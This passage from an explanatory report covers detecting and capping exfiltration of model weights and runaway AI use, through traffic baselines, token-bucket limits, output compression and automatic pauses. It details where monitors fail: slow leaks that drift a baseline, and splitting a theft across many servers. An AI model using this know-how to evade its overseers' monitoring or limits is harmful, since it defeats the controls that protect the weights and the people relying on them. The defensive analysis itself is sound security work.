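Seasonal baselines suit some AI services better than others. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 10.31 million requests recorded over 213 days at an organisation that provided OpenAI's models to more than 3,000 users. Chat use peaked during working hours and fell at night and at weekends. API use had no regular daily or weekly pattern and came in dense bursts, which suggests that programs sent many of the requests. A weekly baseline would remove much of the variation from chat traffic but little from API traffic.

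In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud. They measured burstiness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. It equals 1 when requests arrive at random and is higher when they come in bursts.

Burstier traffic needs a wider margin. If the gaps between requests are independent, the standard deviation of the number of requests in a long window is roughly the gaps' coefficient of variation times the square root of the average number. An account that averages 600 requests an hour would have a standard deviation of about 24 with random arrivals, where the coefficient is 1, and about 49 with a coefficient of 2. A margin of four standard deviations would double from 98 requests to 196.

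The coefficient also changes over time. The largest general-purpose model in the study had bursty traffic on Monday and Tuesday but steady traffic on Thursday and Friday. A margin based on the end of that week would have been too small for the beginning, so the records should cover several weeks even if the average looks stable.

Much of this variation came from a few customers. For one model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and changes in their request rates largely explained the changes in overall traffic patterns. An operator could therefore set a separate baseline for each large client and a shared one for the rest. Traffic to models that reason at length before answering was less bursty and less concentrated, with the top 10 of 25,913 clients sending half the requests.

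AI agents have a different pattern. *TraceLab* (2026) notes that coding agents call a model whenever a tool returns a result, then often wait for a person. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examines 24 hours of traffic from three deployed agents, including 35,037 coding-agent sessions, and finds that sessions spend far longer idle than working.

Thresholds based on the mean and standard deviation work poorly for agents that are idle most of the time. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls a minute when active but is idle for 95% of the time. Its mean is 2 calls a minute and its standard deviation is 8.7. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean is about 28 calls a minute, so every active minute would raise an alarm. A threshold based on a quantile of the call rate during active minutes would be better for detecting unusually intense use, and one based on total daily calls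 would be better for detecting an agent that stays active too long.

The published agent traces are too short to provide a baseline, so a company that runs agents has to collect its own records. A 24-hour trace covers each hour of the day only once and cannot show a weekly cycle. *SMetric* (2026) uses two traces from a commercial coding service, but both cover the same two hours of one morning in May 2026.

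### Quiet streams and groups of accounts

Multiples of normal use are too erratic to set a threshold for a quiet stream, and a server that normally sends nothing has no variation to measure. In both cases, the operator can use the harm-based limit alone, for example 2 GB in an hour. A smaller transfer would then stay below the threshold, however unusual it was.

Combining quiet streams gives a steadier baseline, but only helps to detect certain leaks. Suppose 100 independent accounts each have a standard deviation of 4 requests an hour. Their total has a standard deviation of 4 × √100 = 40. Now add 80 requests an hour:

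| Where the extra requests appear | Rise in each affected account | Rise in the group total |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 20 standard deviations | 2 standard deviations |
| Evenly across all 100 | 0.2 | 2 |

Individual thresholds easily detect the concentrated rise, but only the group total has much chance of revealing the distributed one. The operator therefore needs both kinds of threshold, using group totals for cases like the copying of Claude. But each extra group adds false alarms, and grouping helps less if the accounts are busy at the same times. When their use rises and falls together, the standard deviation of the total is 400 instead of 40, so 80 extra requests are only 0.2 standard deviations.

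Groups work best when their members have something in common. Google prefers to combine services that the same fault would affect. Accounts can be grouped in a similar way, by shared payment method or owner. A random group of 100 accounts would usually contain only a few of those used in a copying campaign.

### Testing before the alarms go live

An operator can replay past records through a proposed rule and count the alarms. The operator should choose the threshold using one period and test it on a later one, because a threshold will look good on the data used to choose it. Even if a year's replay gives no false alarms, the rule could average as many as three a year, since a rule with that average has a 5% chance of producing none in a given year.

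The operator can also use replay to measure detection by adding an artificial leak to the records, as Ozery and colleagues did with DNS traffic. Starting the same 1.03 MB/s leak at a hundred different times would show the average and worst losses, including those from leaks that begin during a quiet night or just after a busy spell. The operator should first check the records for unexplained transfers, because a past theft could raise the threshold and make new thefts harder to detect.

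Past records may not show delays in readings or how the live system treats missing data. A silent run tests this by recording alarms without paging anyone. With the original hourly rule on 1,000 streams, the operator should expect about 23 false alarms a month. If 200 arrive, the noise estimate is probably wrong, and the silent run lets the operator find this out before responders start ignoring the alarms. Existing alarms should stay on during the silent run, and someone should still review the new ones, since a real theft could happen that month.

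The operator can also send a harmless test file of known size to an unapproved address that it controls. This checks the whole path from the meter to the responder, which replay cannot do.

### Updating the baseline

Normal use changes, so a fixed baseline eventually produces too many false alarms or hides too much abnormal use. For drifting data, Siffer and colleagues subtract a moving average of recent normal readings and apply the threshold to what remains. They leave flagged readings out of the average, so a large theft cannot immediately raise the baseline.

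Because the method leaves out flagged readings, the baseline never adjusts to a permanent increase large enough to exceed the threshold. If a new customer adds that much traffic, the alarm keeps returning until someone accepts the new level. The method also keeps using old peaks. In a test on magnetic-field measurements, peaks recorded much earlier kept its upper limit high after the signal had changed. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only a fixed number of recent peaks.

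More seriously, any baseline that follows recent use can also follow a slow unauthorised rise. Leaving out flagged readings does not help, because no single reading looks abnormal enough to be flagged. Limiting the size of each update helps only for a while. The spacecraft method lets its threshold change by at most 5% per window, but the threshold could still double in 15 updates.

The operator can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed baseline alongside the updated one and comparing current use with both. The updated baseline keeps short-term alarms accurate, while the fixed one shows the total change since somebody last approved it. A person should then account for any large difference, for example by matching it to new customers or products. This method will not reveal a leak that was already present when the operator set the fixed baseline, or one hidden within growth that the company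 expected.

### A procedure for the running example

The measurements in these steps are invented, like the rest of the example.

1. **Choose the tolerable loss.** The operator keeps the allowance of 100 GB in 30 days, and decides to page someone at 2 GB in an hour and issue a ticket at 10 GB in three days.

2. **Separate approved destinations.** The operator lists the storage locations and services that should receive data, and names someone responsible for each. The remaining traffic averages 0.5 MB/s.

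3. **Build the baseline.** It takes at least nine weeks of records, removes known incidents and calculates a mean for each hour of the week. It saves a copy of this baseline that will not update.

4. **Measure the noise over each window.** After subtracting the baseline, the operator finds a standard deviation of 0.1 MB/s for hourly averages and 0.04 MB/s for three-day averages. Both are higher than independent samples would give.

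5. **Compare the noise with the harm.** The hourly limit of 2 GB is a margin of 0.56 MB/s, or 5.6 standard deviations, so the operator can use it. The three-day limit of 10 GB is only about one standard deviation. At four standard deviations, the ticket would come at about 41 GB, so the operator must accept that or divide the traffic further.

6. **Set limits for the approved traffic.** These come from the noise, with a margin of at least 2.07 MB/s for the approved traffic as a whole and a smaller one for each destination that has steady use.

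7. **Replay the records with artificial leaks.** A leak of 1.03 MB/s to an unapproved address should trigger the hourly alarm by the end of its first full hour, after about 3.7 GB. The original rule lost 163 GB on average. If the replay shows a much larger loss, the operator returns to step 4.

8. **Run silently for four weeks.** The hourly rule should produce almost no alarms. The operator investigates each one and corrects the list of destinations or the estimate of noise before paging anyone.

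9. **Update monthly and check the total change.** A permanent rise of 0.039 MB/s in the unexplained traffic would use the whole 100 GB allowance every 30 days. If the updated average differs from the saved baseline by more than that, someone has to explain the difference before the operator accepts the new baseline.

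## When should a hard limit back up the alarm?

An alarm reports abnormal use, but data keeps leaving until someone acts. A hard limit caps how much data can leave in a given period, so it bounds the loss even if nobody notices.

Some thefts can finish before responders have time to act on an alarm. A network connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1,250 MB/s, so it could move the running example's 1 TB of weights in about 13 minutes. If one-minute readings arrive five minutes late, 450 GB will have left before the first abnormal reading appears, and responders will have about seven minutes to stop the transfer.

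### How a token bucket works

A common type of limit is the token bucket, where the tokens are permits, not the pieces of words that a language model handles. Suppose each permit allows 1 MB of traffic. The limiter adds permits at a steady rate *r* until the bucket holds its maximum, *b*, and removes one for every megabyte sent. When the bucket is empty, traffic has to wait for new permits.

A full bucket allows a burst of size *b*, as fast as the connection can carry it. After that, traffic can flow only at the refill rate. The most that can pass in a period *T* is therefore

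*b* + *r* × *T*.

Suppose the operator in the running example chooses a refill rate of 12 MB/s, slightly above the ordinary 10 MB/s, and a burst allowance of 30 GB:

| Period | Most that can leave | Room for extra data if ordinary traffic continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73 GB | 37 GB |
| 1 day | 1,067 GB | 203 GB |
| 30 days | 31 TB | 5.2 TB |

A hard limit helps greatly against a fast theft. A thief sending an extra 100 MB/s would use up the burst allowance in about five minutes. If responders took five and a half hours to act, as they did at OpenAI in July, the thief could take about 70 GB alongside ordinary traffic, or at most 268 GB by crowding out all other traffic. Without the limit, the thief could take two full copies of the weights in that time.

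The limit would not slow a leak of 1.03 MB/s, which fits in the gap between ordinary traffic and the refill rate and could copy all the weights in 11 days. The operator still needs an alarm to catch a theft this slow.

### Limits based on the size of the weights

Ryan Greenblatt proposed upload limits for protecting model weights in 2024, in the Redwood Research essay cited near the start. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post by Roy Rinberg, explains the idea with a single wire leading out of a GPU. If the wire can carry only 100 GB a day, even an attacker with full control of the GPU can't take more than that, so copying a 1 TB model would take ten days. But a company can't set the limit below the amount of data it has to send its customers.

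Anthropic introduced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits preliminary and experimental, and does not claim that they could already stop a theft of model weights by themselves. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until copying the weights undetected became very difficult, and it said its systems could block traffic when bandwidth looked unusual. It also described the limits as a step towards keeping weights on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, if that became necessary.

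The report gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Two Anthropic employees have since co-written a paper on compressing model output so that companies can set lower limits. A reader commenting on Rinberg's post quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report as mentioning "multi-terabyte model weights". Larger weights take longer to steal under any given limit, but their size does not reveal how low Anthropic's limits now are.

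*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, proposes a stricter design. SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The draft places every system with direct access to the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated network within a single facility. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, which provides a hard cap if detection fails or an attacker bypasses the other controls. An intruder who had taken over the servers could change a limit set in their software more easily than one set in hardware.

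The draft lets each organisation set the number, but the organisation has to consider the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and requires other controls where this isn't true. The assumption suits the draft's main use case, a company that uses its best model to automate its own research, but is harder to meet for a company that sends text to millions of customers.

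### Why a limit alone may buy only a day

Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model also takes up about 1 TB. A limit just high enough for the text would therefore let an attacker copy the model in one day.

The estimate contains an arithmetic slip. Rinberg starts from about a trillion tokens a day at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. At two bytes each, a trillion tokens take up 2 TB, but the post gives 500 GB. Rinberg then assumes that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. Correcting the slip gives 4 TB a day, and copying the model would take six hours.

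But half may be too high a share for output. A reader suggested about a tenth, which would lower the corrected figure to 0.8 TB. The same reader estimated that each data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB of text a day and that model weights also range from 1 to 10 TB. Rinberg largely agreed. Across those ranges, copying the weights could take from 2.4 hours to ten days.

Another reader objected that nobody could use the whole allowance for a day without being noticed, because every customer's request would fail. The attacker would have to stay within the spare capacity that the limit leaves for busy periods, or finish before someone responded to the outage. In the running example, the theft would take 5.6 days using only the spare 2 MB/s, compared with about 22 hours using the whole allowance.

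Rinberg accepted that an attacker was unlikely to take over all the traffic, and noted that copying would take ten times as long with a tenth of it. But the time needed with all the traffic is a minimum that holds whatever the attacker does, and a longer minimum gives monitoring and response more time to work. A limiter is also simple enough to check thoroughly, since it might need fewer than 200 lines of code or just be a wire with limited capacity.

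Rinberg divides thefts by speed:

| Speed | Description | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Finishes before people can intervene | A hard limit makes it intermediate |
| Intermediate | Takes days or weeks | Monitoring and response make it slow |
| Slow | Takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have overtaken the stolen one | None needed, if the weights have really lost their value |

As an example of a fast theft, Rinberg describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 MB per server. A limit on each server would probably let this through, so the operator has to limit traffic through the exit that all the servers share.

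The slow category depends on a judgement about value. A two-year-old model may no longer interest a competitor, but someone could still misuse it to cause harm.

### Making room by compressing the output

A company can lower its limit without cutting off customers if its servers compress text before sending it and a computer outside the boundary decompresses it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much lower this could allow the limit to be.

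Their lossless method, which preserves the text exactly, uses a small language model to predict each token. A token with predicted probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. The computer outside runs the same small model, so it can decode the text. To improve the predictions, the team trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that each suit the model to one kind of conversation.

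The next table assumes that a company produces 1 TB of text a day and sets its limit to match the compressed amount:

| Method | Size after compression | Time to copy 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 day |
| Gzip, a standard compression program | 77% | 1.3 days |
| Small model's predictions | 18% | 5.6 days |
| Predictions with an adapter chosen from the prompt | 10% | 10 days |
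| Predictions with the correct adapter | 9% | 11 days |
| Short rewrite, then compression | 3.4% to 3.9% | 26 to 29 days |

Rinberg's post uses the rounder figures of 5, 10 and 20 days. The middle rows come from real chatbot conversations, while the last comes from competition mathematics, where even the full answers compressed to about 7% of their original size. Results also varied by topic. With the correct adapter, role-play shrank to 5% of its original size but general chat only to 11%.

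Both methods have drawbacks. Lossless compression requires both computers to calculate the same probabilities, and small numerical differences between machines can make the text unreadable. A short rewrite avoids sending the full answer, but the customer receives a different text from the one the model first wrote.

The most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. A small model attempts the problem, generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revises it after a larger model answers them. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the computer inside can run the same small model to generate them. This reduces the data sent to 0.06% to 0.37% of a full answer. According to Rinberg's post, copying the weights at a matching limit would take 250 days, but only if the method worked every time.

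On coding problems that the larger model could solve and the smaller one could not, the method recovered only 38% of the correct answers. When the small model answered its own questions, it recovered 36%, so most of the improvement did not come from the larger model. On a set of very hard questions from many fields, the method recovered 8%, compared with 6.5% when the small model answered its own questions. The larger model had also seen the correct solution before it answered, which would not happen in normal use.

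An attacker could also compress the weights, but weights shrink much less than text does. Cloudflare's *Unweight* describes a lossless method that makes them 15% to 22% smaller. The saving is modest because, in a common 16-bit format, eight bits of each number are almost incompressible, although the other eight, which record its rough size, contain only about 2.6 bits of information (Nikulin, 2026). At a limit of 90 GB a day, a 22% reduction would cut the time needed to copy 1 TB from 11 days to just under 9. An attacker who accepted a less accurate copy could shrink the weights further.

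Compression also helps less when the traffic isn't all text. If half the 10 MB/s in the running example is text and the rest is images and files that are already compressed, shrinking the text to a tenth of its size reduces the total only to 5.5 MB/s, so the operator could lower the limit by only a little less than half.

Another way to set a lower limit is to apply it only to suspicious data. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) suggests checking whether outgoing text looks like something a language model would write. If the company allows only 100 MB of flagged output a day, sending 2 TB of it would take 20,000 days. The author argues that this makes a very high false-alarm rate tolerable. But for a company that sends 1 TB of text a day, 100 MB is 0.01% of the total, so the filter would still have to be very accurate. It must also recognise weights that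 someone has disguised as ordinary text.

Limits based on size protect small files poorly. Rinberg gives the example of a 100 MB private adapter at an organisation that sends out 1 GB a day. An attacker could copy it in 2.4 hours, or in about a day if the organisation used the best lossless compression and lowered its limit to match.

### Limits on calls, spending and processor time

A token bucket can limit spending as well as bytes. The runaway accounting agent has an assumed budget of $100,000 a month. With a burst allowance of $500 and a refill of $5 a minute, the loop would empty the bucket within the first minute, and the agent could spend at most $800 in the hour.

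A short limit like this is too generous over longer periods. At $5 a minute, plus the burst, the agent could still spend about $216,500 in 30 days, more than twice its budget, so the owner also needs a monthly cap. A monthly cap alone would not be enough, because the loop, at about $50,000 an hour, would use up the budget in two hours and leave the agent unable to do its ordinary work for the rest of the month.

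If a limit resets at a fixed time, such as midnight, an account allowed $3,000 a day could also spend $3,000 just before the reset and another $3,000 just after. A limit over a sliding 24 hours prevents this, as does a token bucket with a small burst allowance.

To stop spending in time, the limiter has to count calls before they reach the model. A cap based on AWS's billing data would act a day late. The exact cost of a call is unknown until the model finishes its answer, so the limiter can set aside the maximum possible cost of each call and return the unused part afterwards. Otherwise, many calls in progress at once could push spending past the cap.

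Processor time is harder to protect because unauthorized work can use hours the operator has already approved. Suppose a training job should need 72,000 GPU-hours and the operator caps it at 76,000. If mining takes a tenth of the processor time, the cap limits the mining to 7,600 GPU-hours, but it also stops the job when training is only 95% complete. A check on training output could reveal the problem much earlier without stopping the legitimate work.

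### Automatic pauses

When an alarm fires, an automatic pause stops the activity without waiting for a person. Unlike a hard limit, it can't cap a loss that the alarm misses, but it removes most of the response time, when nearly all of a fast loss occurs.

OpenAI's August 2026 plan moves toward a hard limit but still relies on people. It applies to monitors that read models' written reasoning and actions, not to measures of volume. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page responders at any hour. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

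OpenAI says it is still developing a system to end an evaluation when nobody responds to a page. It is also building tools that let responders stop all evaluations of a particular type at once. CyberScoop reports that unresolved issues will automatically pause the work, which is a stronger claim than the one in OpenAI's plan.

Even so, under the plan, responders no longer need proof of harm to stop a run. The lack of a clear explanation is enough. The rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June, when responders traced the port sweep to a known test and could have called it a false alarm. To prevent the same mistake, the rule has to require responders to check whether someone authorised the behaviour, not just whether its source is known.

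The two half-hour periods could add up to an hour, which is long enough to steal 36% of the weights at an extra 100 MB/s. With the token bucket described earlier, at most 73 GB could leave in that hour, even if all of it was stolen. A hard limit therefore makes it safer to let people investigate before they stop anything.

Automatic pauses can interrupt little work even when some alarms are false. In the running example of 1,000 streams, the hourly rule gives 277 false alarms a year. If each one paused a stream for half an hour, the company would lose 139 of its 8.76 million stream-hours a year, or about 0.002%. That average can understate the harm of pausing a large training run or a stream that serves a hospital, so the operator may prefer to slow such streams to their usual rate while someone investigates.

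### What a tight limit interrupts

A limit that is too low causes outages during ordinary variation in use. The operator can estimate how often this will happen because a token bucket follows the same arithmetic as a CUSUM. The number of permits missing from the bucket corresponds to the CUSUM's running total, the refill rate to its reference level, and the burst allowance to its threshold.

The earlier CUSUM result therefore applies here too. With a refill rate of 12 MB/s and independent samples, a burst allowance of just 3 GB would interrupt ordinary traffic only about once every 3.6 years. An allowance of 30 GB leaves room for large legitimate transfers, but real traffic could still exhaust it. If traffic varies smoothly between 6 MB/s at night and 14 MB/s in the afternoon, it exceeds the refill rate by about 38 GB in total each afternoon. This would exhaust the allowance every day, and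 customers would notice the delay.

The operator could raise the burst allowance, vary the refill rate by time of day, or divide the traffic by destination, which usually gives the best protection. Under the procedure in the previous section, traffic to unapproved destinations averages only 0.5 MB/s. If a bucket with a refill rate of 1 MB/s and a burst allowance of 5 GB limited that traffic, a thief would need at least 11.5 days to copy the weights to those destinations. OpenAI is going further on its research clusters by allowing outbound traffic only to a tightly controlled set of destinations. The operator still needs a separate limit for approved traffic, since a thief might find a way to use it.

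Some legitimate work, such as moving a model to another data centre, far exceeds any sensible limit. The SL5 draft requires organisations to make such transfers on encrypted physical media. It acknowledges that this could make training across distant sites impractical, because the sites must regularly exchange large amounts of data.

A less strict operator could allow temporary exceptions, but each one creates a way around the limit. Anthropic requires a second person to approve an employee's access to model weights, and the permission expires automatically. Temporary increases in an outbound limit could be handled the same way. The company's 2025 report lists reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its remaining tasks.

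### When an alarm is enough

An alarm is enough if the worst loss before someone responds would be tolerable. With *C* for the highest rate the system can reach, the condition is

*C* × (*D* + *A*) ≤ tolerable loss,

where *D* and *A* are again the detection delay and the response time. A server whose connection carries at most 10 MB/s can send 72 GB in two hours. If the operator can detect and stop a leak within two hours and would tolerate a loss of 100 GB, the connection already provides a sufficient limit. On the 10-gigabit connection, the same 100 GB would leave in 80 seconds.

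The detection delay in this formula has to cover any slower leaks that matter as well as the fastest one. A slow leak may take days to detect, but it moves less data each hour, so the operator should use the replay tests from the previous section to find the largest loss across a range of leak rates.

An alarm is also often the better choice when the company can recover from the loss and an interruption would cost more. If somebody diverts 100 processors worth $3 an hour each for a 60-hour weekend, the company loses $18,000. Automatically stopping a large training run over a false alarm could easily cost more. But the company can't get stolen weights back, so a hard limit is worth some inconvenience wherever the connection is fast enough to carry them out before anyone responds.
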